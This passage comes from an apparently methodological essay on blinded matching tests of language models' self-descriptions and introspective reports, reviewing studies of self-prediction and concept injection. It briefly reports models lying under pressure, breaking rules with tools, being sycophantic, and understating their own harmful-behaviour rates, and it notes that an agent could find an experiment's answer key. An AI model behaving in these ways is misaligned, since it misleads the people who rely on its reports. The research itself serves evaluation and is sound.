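To check whether the order gives the answer away, the program pairs the first profile with the first user, the second with the second, and so on. It should get about one right if the order is random, but it will get many more if both lists are still sorted by the date on which the users signed up. File names and timestamps can also reveal that order. The experimenter should rename the files and have a computer shuffle each list separately, with a new order for every judge, and should do the same for everything else in the packet. SRI had shuffled the main list of sites for Hammid's series, but it also gave the judge separate pages about the sites, and the order of those pages had a correlation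 of 0.83 with the order of the visits.

For length, the program matches the longest profile to the user with the longest record, because talkative users may get longer profiles. Fixing the length of both profiles and records removes this cue, which is especially important when language models are the judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and three language models rate how wordy other models' answers were. The models' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, but the people's ratings correlated at only 0.44.

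To check for position cues, the program always picks the first option. With five options it should score 20%, and it will score exactly that if the target appears equally often in each position. Model judges tend to favour certain positions, and the Quine Test, described in the next section, also had order effects. The experimenter can present each trial five times, with the target in a different position each time, and average the results so that no position has an advantage.

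Shuffling also doesn't remove the bias that arises when describers favour certain answers. Marks describes an experiment in which volunteers around North America tried to describe a mineral sample they couldn't see. Judges matched eight of the 33 descriptions to the right one of ten minerals, compared with 3.3 expected from guessing. But the volunteers tended to describe something like opal or salt whatever the target was. When the target was one of those two, judges matched five of ten descriptions correctly. They matched only three of the other 23, compared with 2.3 expected from guessing. A model with a favourite answer could do well in the same way if the experimenter happened to use that answer often. The permutation test described earlier allows for this.

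### Who should judge

| Judge | What the judge knows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person described | A lifetime of private evidence | Recognises topics and phrases from the chats, and may reject an unflattering truth |
| Friends, colleagues or therapists | Years of observation, often in one setting | Recognise facts about the person's life that the writer simply copied |
| Strangers | Only what the experimenter shows them | May have too little evidence or not try hard |
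| Experts | The same evidence, plus training | May be overconfident and share the same mistaken habits |
| Trained classifiers | Patterns in labelled examples | Use any cue that works, including style |
| Language models | The evidence, plus what they learned in training | Share errors and stereotypes with each other and with the author |

Users may not be good judges of their own profiles, since Carlson's volunteers couldn't recognise their own results on a standard personality test. Friends can check some claims better than others. Contreras cites research finding that people's self-ratings agree best with other people's ratings on traits that are easy to observe and not strongly flattering or unflattering. A friend would probably know whether Bo finishes his projects, but not whether he secretly fears failure.

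Leakage is easier to control when the judges are strangers, because the experimenter chooses everything they see. For self-reports, strangers are better judges than people who use the models every day, because daily users may recognise a model's writing. Classifiers are most useful before the real test. If a classifier trained on the paraphrased texts can't identify who wrote them, a human judge probably can't identify the writers by style either.

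Experts may notice things that strangers miss, but the experimenter should test this rather than assume it. Screening judges in advance, as Tart did, is reasonable if the practice material is known to contain the relevant information. For profiles, judges could practise on descriptions of people who aren't in the main test, written by those people's close friends. The experimenter should set the pass mark beforehand and report how many candidate judges failed.

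### Models judging models

Language models can sometimes recognise their own unlabelled writing. In one guessing game, a model produces one word per turn and sees it next to a word from another source, without being told which is which. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always identified its own words when it could reason before answering. It usually succeeded even when the other words came from the same model responding to a neutral request. In its reasoning, it cited stylistic cues such as a liking for long, ornate words like "kaleidoscope" and "luminescence". When the other source copied its words a few turns late and then continued with similar ones, the model did no better than chance. It therefore appears to have relied on the words themselves, which an outside judge could also have read.

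A model may also prefer its own writing. Contreras lists this as a known bias of model judges, along with favoring certain positions and longer answers. In a matching test, a judge with this bias can be right just because it wrote the target. The experimenter can check for this by comparing how often the judge picks its own text when it is the target and when it is a decoy. If the rates are 50% and 45%, most of the judge's apparent success comes from the preference. Contreras avoided the most direct form of this problem by not letting model judges rate models from their own developer.

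But this doesn't help with biases that models from different developers share, and Contreras found signs of one. The June 2026 study asked 25 models to rate themselves on 300 statements and derived five traits from the answers, including responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. The models' self-ratings on this trait correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings of their actual behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The model judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other. So the self-ratings and the model judges' ratings seem to share something that people's ratings lack. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't fully explain the overlap, because the correlation between self-ratings and model judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them.

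The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.042), and it would not be significant after correcting for the five traits tested. On the other four traits, the self-ratings didn't clearly correlate with the model judges' ratings. The people's ratings were also less reliable, but that explains only part of the gap, since correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established", which seems right. One plausible explanation is that developers train their models towards a similar idea of a good assistant, which affects both how models describe themselves and what they notice in other models' answers.

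Contreras measured correlations and did not run a matching test, but a shared bias could affect a matching test too. Model judges might use that bias to match self-reports to behaviour correctly, while people with the same materials did no better than guessing. The self-reports would then contain real information about the models, but it might not help a person predict what using them is like. Experimenters who rely on model judges should therefore have people judge some of the same trials, and should report the two scores separately.

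### Blinding everyone else

Whoever selects the material for the judges also needs to be blind. In one remote-viewing experiment, after the subject had described each site, someone chose one of several photographs of it to show the judges. Marks points out that anyone who knew the description could have picked the photograph that fitted it best. The same could happen if an experimenter reads Carla's profile and then decides which of her messages to show the judges. Selecting the messages at random, or by a rule fixed in advance, avoids this.

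Editors and translators can leak the answer as well. In an experiment between Rome and Detroit, someone who had visited the sites in Rome also translated the subject's descriptions into Italian for the judges. The National Academies considered this serious enough to disqualify the result. A model that paraphrases profiles could leak the answer in the same way, so it should receive only one profile at a time and no information about the user.

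Whoever writes a description has to know something about the subject, but shouldn't know which decoys the judges will see. Otherwise the writer could produce something that separates Deniz from those four people without describing her well. An AI writing self-reports also shouldn't know what the experimenter has changed, or what the records of its behaviour contain.

When the author, editor and judge are all language models, the experimenter has to keep their contexts apart, meaning the text and files that each one can use:

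- Each model call starts a new conversation, with memory turned off. Contreras did this for every questionnaire item, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.
- The author, editor and judge have no shared folder, search tool or message history. An agent with access to the experiment's files may find the answer key without anyone having meant to show it.
- An ordinary program assigns random codes, passes on only the permitted text and keeps the key. The judge never receives the prompt that produced a description, since that prompt may name the subject.
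- The program saves the exact input to every call, so that someone else can search it for names, dates and other cues.

Before the real test, the experimenter can put a made-up word in the author's private instructions and tell the judge to report any unusual words it can see. If the judge reports that word, its context isn't properly separated from the author's. The separation may be incomplete even if the judge doesn't report the word, so the experimenter should still read a sample of the saved inputs.

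## Testing what models say about their own preferences and behaviour

A matching test of self-reports needs a record of what each model chose and a description that the model wrote of itself.

### A protocol for self-descriptions

Suppose an experimenter has twenty models and wants to know whether each one's self-description fits its own choices better than it fits the others'. The test could run as follows:

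1. Check that each model has preferences to describe, by asking every question with the options in both orders. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, screened 22 model configurations this way. Llama 3.1 8B changed its choice with the order 78% of the time, so a record of its choices would mostly show which option came first.
2. Record each model's choices on a fixed set of questions with two options each. Ask each question several times, in a new conversation each time, then divide the questions into two halves. Forced choices are easier to score than free text. Contreras found that people's and model judges' ratings of how deferential an individual answer was had a correlation of only 0.14.
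3. In a separate conversation, ask each model to describe its preferences on the topics that the questions cover, in a fixed number of words.
4. Have other writers describe the same models from outside evidence.
5. Show a blind judge one model's choices from the second half, as a table, with five descriptions of the same kind. The judge picks the description that fits.
6. Compare the scores for the different kinds of description, model by model.

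The separate conversation in step 3 matters because a model that can see its own self-report may act to match it. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), when self-reports and behaviour came from the same session, models' answers to a detailed questionnaire predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. The link was weaker across separate sessions and disappeared for sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion).

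Four kinds of description are worth collecting:

| Description | Writer | What the writer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The subject | Only the request |
| Description from reputation | Another model | The subject's name |
| Observer-written description | Another model | The subject's choices on the first half |
| Self-written from the record | The subject | The same choices, without being told whose they are |

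Suppose judges score 40% with the self-reports, 38% with the descriptions from reputation and 55% with the observer-written ones, when guessing would give 20%. The self-reports then contain information about the models, but hardly more than another model could have supplied from the subject's name alone. The observer's descriptions are the better source when the choices can be recorded. If the subjects did better than the observers when both worked from the same record, the subjects would seem to be adding something of their own.

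### What an outsider could have inferred

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access, since people can feel it without observing their own behaviour. Whether language models have similar access depends partly on how strictly one defines introspection.

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lightweight definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state caused the description. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They had a model write a sentence about elephants and then say, judging by the sentence, whether its temperature was high or low.

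Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation.

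One experiment tested four models from OpenAI and Google, varying both the request and the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a high or low temperature, using settings that were clearly one or the other. The models did no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

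In the protocol above, the description from reputation and the self-report take about the same computation, since each needs one short request. The observer-written description takes far more, because 55 questions in the first half with four answers to each require 220 requests before the observer starts writing. A self-report could therefore do worse than the observer-written description and still meet Song and colleagues' requirement. But it would have to do better than the description from reputation and anything else an outsider could do with as little computation.

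### Questionnaires and behaviour

Personality questionnaires are the simplest kind of self-report to check. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two standard questionnaires and several tasks adapted from psychology. One task was a card game that measures risk-taking. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and behaviour in the tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% in that direction.

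Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable, then tried to detect this instruction from the models' questionnaire answers and behaviour. Across three versions of the instruction, agreeableness scores on the questionnaires predicted its presence with logistic coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. For giving in to the user, the coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.32. A judge could thus have easily picked out the instructed models from their self-reports, but would have had difficulty doing so from their behaviour.

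A matching test doesn't require models to resemble people, so the 52% figure is less damaging to self-reports than it looks. If models that called themselves agreeable reliably took more risks, judges could learn that pattern and use it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain away. It compared 25 models using scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements themselves, and the models' self-reports often failed to predict which of them would show more of a trait than the others, which is the information a judge needs.

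### Whose behaviour do the answers fit?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran something close to a matching test. They measured 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) on nine sets of behavioural tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each test had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an exam subject, and the measure was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The models then predicted their own rates for each condition. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% both for itself and for a capable AI assistant in general.

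The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Showing models the questions improved their predictions, but asking them about themselves did not. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions correlated at 0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models', so a judge matching predictions to behaviour would have had very little information for telling the models apart.

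The average of the other models' self-predictions did better still, at 0.35. That comparison is a little unfair, because averaging several noisy predictions improves them whichever model they describe. The difference between 0.27 and 0.25 doesn't have this problem.

When models were given their own results on other conditions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 served as an observer. It was given the same results and told which model they came from, and its predictions correlated with that model's behaviour at 0.28.

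The models could have failed because little of their behaviour was specific to them. On a test of which exam subjects were hard, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so even perfect self-knowledge would hardly have helped. On some of the tool-using tests, up to about 97% was model-specific, but the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and may have been unable to foresee the rest.

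The one change from asking models about themselves was that, on tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description of the situation. A matching test could easily miss this, because judges can still tell the models apart if every model lowers its predictions for itself by the same amount. The difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a model with customers' money.

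### The Quine Test

Babu and colleagues tested whether a model could describe itself well enough for another model to reproduce its choices. Such a description would resemble a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Ten models from nine developers answered 110 questions, each with two short options, such as a memorable rounded figure or the exact, awkward one for a headline. Each model also wrote descriptions of itself. Another model, the receiver, then answered the same questions with one of these descriptions as its system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions).

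Babu and colleagues measured how closely two sets of choices agreed with a score they call fidelity:

F = 1 − average over questions of [H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2]

Here p and q are the rates at which the two models choose the first option, and H is the entropy of a rate in bits, which is 0 for a model that always chooses the same option and 1 for a model that chooses each half the time. Fidelity is 1 if the models have identical rates on every question, and 0 if, on every question, one always chooses the first option and the other always chooses the second. If the author always picks the rounded figure and the receiver picks it half the time, that question contributes 0.69 rather than 0.5, so fidelity is not the percentage of matching answers. A model that answered all the questions twice had a fidelity to itself of 0.979, and pairs of different models averaged about 0.89 before reading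 anything.

The self-descriptions did not bring the receivers closer to the authors on average. With descriptions of about 500 words, mean fidelity over 20 pairings fell from 0.892 to 0.875. In one pairing, GLM-4.5-Air's fidelity to DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.886 to 0.831 after it was given DeepSeek's self-description. Shorter and longer descriptions did no better. Telling the author what the text was for did not help, and neither did telling the receiver to answer exactly as the entity described would. For every kind of self-description used as a system prompt, the upper 95% limit on the average gain was below 0.01.

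System prompts can change a model's choices by more than that. When the prompt listed the author's answers to the 110 questions, fidelity rose to 0.955–0.960 in the three groups of models tested. But copying a list is easier than applying a description, so Babu and colleagues added a control with assigned personas.

The test used three policies of about 150 words each, one for each persona: a cautious guardian, a risk-taking pioneer, and a ledger-keeper who adds up everyone's welfare. A model following one of these policies described itself, and another model received the description.

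| Text in the receiver's prompt | Average change in fidelity |
|---|---|
| The policy | +0.198 |
| A self-description written under the policy | +0.185 |
| An ordinary self-description, same questions | −0.010 |

Receivers can therefore act on a self-description if it contains the right information. The comparison favours the personas, though. The models given personas had the policy in their prompts and could restate it. Receivers also had more room to improve with the personas, since they started at a fidelity of about 0.68 to them and about 0.86 to the ordinary models. In addition, the ordinary models didn't know what the questions would be about when they described themselves. A model might know that it prefers exact figures but not think to mention headlines in 500 words about itself.

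The results gave slight evidence that the descriptions contained information about the models that wrote them. On average, receivers ended up 0.006 closer to a model after reading its description than after reading a third model's. The main method gave a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.011, but a second way of resampling the questions gave an interval that included zero.

### Who wrote the description

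The Quine Test also shows how easily an observer comparison can mislead. When three models read their own self-descriptions, their fidelity to their usual choices was 0.904. It fell to 0.771 when they read descriptions that other models had written from 90 of their recorded choices. This drop does not establish privileged access, because the self-describing models and the observers had worked from different evidence.

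Babu and colleagues then gave the authors the same 90 choices, without revealing whose they were, and the same instructions as the observers. The resulting descriptions scored 0.781, so nearly all of the advantage had gone. The 90 questions had failed the screening for stable answers, and a third of DeepSeek's recorded preferences on them were ties. With stable questions, the observers' descriptions scored 0.846 and the authors' own scored 0.852. Neither comparison showed a clear advantage for the authors.

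The higher score for ordinary self-descriptions doesn't show that they were informative either. The models that wrote them scored 0.979 for fidelity to their own usual choices when given no description. Reading about themselves moved them away from those choices, and on average across all ten models it did so more than reading about ocean currents.

The order of options also caused a problem. Some prompts listed examples of the author's choices, always with the chosen option first. In one group of models, this made receivers pick the first option 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%, and fidelity fell by about 0.06. When the questions were stable and the order was random, fidelity fell by only 0.008, which is indistinguishable from no change.

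### Reconstruction and matching

In a reconstruction test like this one, the receiver has to act on the description, while the judge in a matching test only has to recognise whom it fits. A description could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model writes that it always prefers exact figures to rounded ones, and no other model in the set does. A judge could identify the model from that sentence alone, but the sentence would help a receiver with only a few of the 110 questions. The receiver might also follow its own habits despite the prompt, or apply the description to questions where it isn't relevant.

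Conversely, a description could improve reconstruction even if no judge could tell which assistant had written it. This could happen when the description fits most AI assistants and its author is a typical one, because it would make an unusual receiver more like the author. An experimenter can check for this as Babu and colleagues did, by testing whether a third model's description works just as well.

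They also ran an analysis that resembles a matching test with two options. For each receiver in a group of three models, they checked whether it had moved further towards the description's true author or the other possible author. Receivers moved further towards the true author in 46 of 96 cases, when guessing would give 48. Because this analysis still tested the receivers' reactions, a judge who compared the descriptions directly with the choice records might have found differences that the receivers didn't act on. Babu and colleagues have released 198 descriptions and their records of the models' answers, so someone could now try this direct comparison after removing any names.

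### When models do predict themselves

The best-known evidence on the other side dates from 2024. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as whether it would continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 with an even number. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of task, the first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour. Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the stronger model overall.

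Binder and colleagues then trained a model to behave differently on certain prompts. Its behaviour also shifted on other prompts, and its predictions of its own behaviour changed to match, even though nobody had given it examples of that new behaviour. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

The ability was limited. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, and models failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may compute its answer internally and then use that answer to work out the property it was asked about. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would be privileged access, but not that it would show a model monitoring its own states.

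Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of thing they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model could end up describing how it used to behave. The gains might have been limited because a model can work out from a prompt whether its next number will be even, but it does not compute in any one conversation how often it gives in to users across hundreds of them.

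*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any special training, models' explanations of their decisions helped other models predict what they would decide in similar cases. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its decision about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors.

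To test whether the source mattered, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations removed a larger share of the predictors' errors than the replacements did. The difference was clear in all five families and ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is a better result for self-reports than Blandfort and Pawar's, perhaps because each explanation concerned a single decision.

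The other models in the comparison were explaining their own answers and hadn't studied the first model's decisions. An observer who had seen a few hundred of those decisions might have explained them better. The explanations could also be badly wrong. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

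### Preferences drawn at random

As with user profiles, a true self-report gives a judge little information if it fits most models. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning preferences at random. If a coin toss decides whether a model will prefer large flats or small ones, common sense doesn't help to guess the answer, and a correct report has a likelihood ratio of 2.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 agents, each of whom chose between two options of the same kind. An agent called Macbeth, for instance, chose between two condos. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and they gave each agent a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The agent chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers then trained the models on 50 choices by each agent,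 without showing the models the weights.

The models then made new choices on each agent's behalf, and Plunkett and colleagues used these choices to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, the models reported these weights themselves. Reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, which had not had this training, answered the same questions, and their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could explain very little of the trained models' success. Training the trained models further to report some agents' weights raised the correlations for the other agents to about 0.75.

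Random assignment doesn't show how the models produced accurate reports. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices might also have taught the models to give matching reports without introspection. Random assignment also doesn't show how accurately models can report the preferences they already have. The two models' reports for new agents with no assigned preferences correlated with their choices at 0.46 and 0.40, but common sense could have guided both the reports and the choices.

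The same approach would make a very good matching test. An experimenter could train forty copies of one model to choose between flats, giving each copy its own random weights for five features, and could train more copies if needed. Because the copies would share a base model, style and model family should reveal little about which copy wrote a report. Considering only whether each weight is positive or negative, there are 32 equally likely patterns. A report that got all five signs right would let a judge pick the copy's choices from a set of five about 94% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues' existing agents wouldn't suit this test because each chose between different kinds of things. A judge could match the Macbeth agent's report to its choices just by noticing that both were about condos.

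The experimenter would have to decide how long to train the copies. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models and tested them at intervals during training. These are the correlations for a version of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters:

| Training steps | Choices and assigned weights | Reports and choices |
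|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose correctly long before it could describe its choices, and it came to report them accurately without being trained to. The smaller Qwen models learned to choose about equally well but didn't develop accurate reports. Someone who tested a small model, or stopped training early, could have concluded that models can't report their preferences.

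Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference in layers early enough for the parts that produce the report to use it. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became markedly more accurate.

They also looked for a way to detect accurate reporting without reading the reports. They made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same agent's choices, with one model that reported accurately and one that didn't. For each model, they estimated which of the newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in the accurate models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08, which suggests that the same stored preference drove both their choices and their reports. However, the two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify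 a single model with confidence. All the accurate models also started from a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, so some of the difference might come from the extra training.

For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain. Judges who took such reports at face value would tend to score below chance, even though the reports contained information about the models' preferences.

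## Testing what models say about their internal states

Internal states are convenient for a matching test because an experimenter can set one for a single trial and know what it contains, whereas measuring a model's preferences takes many choices. The usual method is concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes and passes on) without changing the text the model reads. The model then reports on its state, and a blind judge has to say which of several concepts the report came from, or whether it came from a sham trial in which the experimenter added nothing.

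Few experiments so far have used blinded matching. In most, researchers asked the model whether it noticed anything, and a grader who already knew the answer checked its reply.

### Lindsey's injected thoughts

The other experiments build on one from October 2025, in which Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). To make a vector for bread, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. In each trial, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so half the time, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a vector at one layer while the model read the question and answered it.

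Lindsey set four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
- Grounding: the report depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to say so fails here, although it is right.
- Internality: the state influences the report inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
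- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before describing it. An injection might simply push a model towards the word "love". The model could then begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having noticed anything.

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, enforced the third criterion by accepting an answer only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept. Lindsey did not test the fourth criterion directly. The yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, because an urge to say "bread" does not by itself make the model answer "yes".

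Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 sham trials. Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so a true rate from about 11% to 33% would fit the result, and choosing the best of many settings tends to inflate the score. But luck can't explain much of the result, because Opus 4.1 scored 18% in another 50 trials with a reworded prompt. That prompt invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could talk about an injected concept, such as bread, without claiming a detection.

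Lindsey also asked the models 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that injection didn't make them answer yes more often. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

The grader in these trials was not blind, because it saw the injected word and had to decide whether the answer was about it. Lindsey's second task is closer to a matching test. The model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's words. The model then named the word it was thinking of or, in a separate run, repeated the sentence. The grader saw only the named word and picked the most closely related of ten candidates, without knowing which one Lindsey had injected. All the models Lindsey compared scored well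 above chance on naming the concept and repeating the sentence correctly. A blind judge can therefore learn something about a model's activations from a single word. But this task does not meet the fourth criterion, since the injection may only have made the model more likely to say the word.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted a word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had added the vector for that word to the activations just before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 accepted it as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. The claim of intent apparently depended on the model's earlier activations, so it was grounded, but it was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

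### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

A model can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Suppose a model detects 40% of injections, never raises a false alarm, and always guesses "apple", whatever the concept is. If half the trials are shams, a judge reading its reports can tell injections from shams 70% of the time, but will pick the right concept from ten options only 10% of the time, which is chance.

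Two of the largest open-weight models behave rather like this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts and injected them at many different layers. These are the rates at the worst and best layers, leaving out garbled and irrelevant answers:

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect a thought | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
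| Named the concept correctly | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms in sham trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The sham trials were too few to show that false alarms are very rare. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 sham trials, but its true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

"Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete things with no apparent connection to the injected concept. The volunteers who described opal or salt whatever the mineral had a similar habit, so a matching test needs the same precaution of using each concept equally often. The grader knew the target and was told to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, so it might have accepted "apple" when the concept was fruit or cherry. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that the grader was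 sometimes too permissive, and in one experiment they counted only mentions of the word itself.

That experiment stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen still claimed to detect an injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. In another experiment, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, with the average reaching 43 words at one layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects something unusual, and the continuing injection then pushes its answer towards the concept. If they are right, even correct names are weak evidence of what the model noticed.

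### When an injection makes "yes" more likely

Sham trials can show whether a model habitually claims to detect thoughts, but not whether the injection itself makes it say yes. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into a model while it read a transcript of a researcher questioning another model, and asked it whether the other model had an injected thought. The transcript contained no evidence of one, but for injections at many layers, the model said yes about as often as when asked about itself. Lindsey's questions about breathing underwater would not have revealed this bias because they were too unlike the question about injected thoughts.

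The bias did not explain all of the results. At some layers, the model said yes much more often about itself than about the other model. At one such layer, with a strong injection, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at the same setting more often than it made either of these claims.

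In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap between the two kinds of question as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in this interpretation. The question about the other model came with a longer prompt, and when they asked the question about the model itself with a prompt of similar length, the detection rate was just as low. When both prompts were short, the gap was smaller but often still there. Experiments that use this control should therefore match the prompts for length.

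Another possibility is that the model detects something odd but can't distinguish a change in its activations from odd text. Singh and colleagues tested this with "gaslight" prompts, which mimicked injection without changing the model's activations. These prompts described the model as obsessed with, say, rivers and required it to mention them in every response. When its only options were to report an injected thought or nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of gaslight trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with real injections and none of the sham trials.

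That is a slightly unfair test, because the model had no way to say that the text was responsible. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option. These are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings they tried:

| What really happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
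| Manipulated prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the model attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Its answer in a single case is unreliable, but a blind judge could still learn something from these answers, because "injected thought" was more than twice as common after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. This is partly because the model detected injections more often than manipulated prompts. Among trials in which it reported any interference, it attributed the interference to an injection 52% of the time after a real one and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. With the other wording, the model was near chance and favoured "injected thought".

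Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of test, in which the text varies from trial to trial. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about everyday moral behaviour, labelled according to its own activations, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers did as well or better using only the input representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, so the model's success is not good evidence that it could read its activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. Concept injection avoids this form of leakage by keeping the text the same in every trial.

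### Ferrara's test of eight models

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used several controls to test eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The models worked on items from 12 standard benchmarks. Ferrara altered their activations, for instance by scaling or replacing them, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. The alterations did not represent particular concepts, so the study tested only whether models could detect a change, not whether they could identify it.

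The tests included two comparisons besides sham trials. One used random perturbations adjusted to disrupt the model's next-word probabilities as much as the targeted alteration did. Earlier studies had matched random vectors only for size, but a random vector usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful one of the same size, so a model might seem to recognise a concept when it is only reacting to the greater disruption. The other comparison used an unaltered copy of the model, which read only the visible text and answered similar questions. If this copy does as well as the altered model, the altered model's report contains nothing that an outsider couldn't have inferred from the text.

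In the largest set of trials, with 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. An equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

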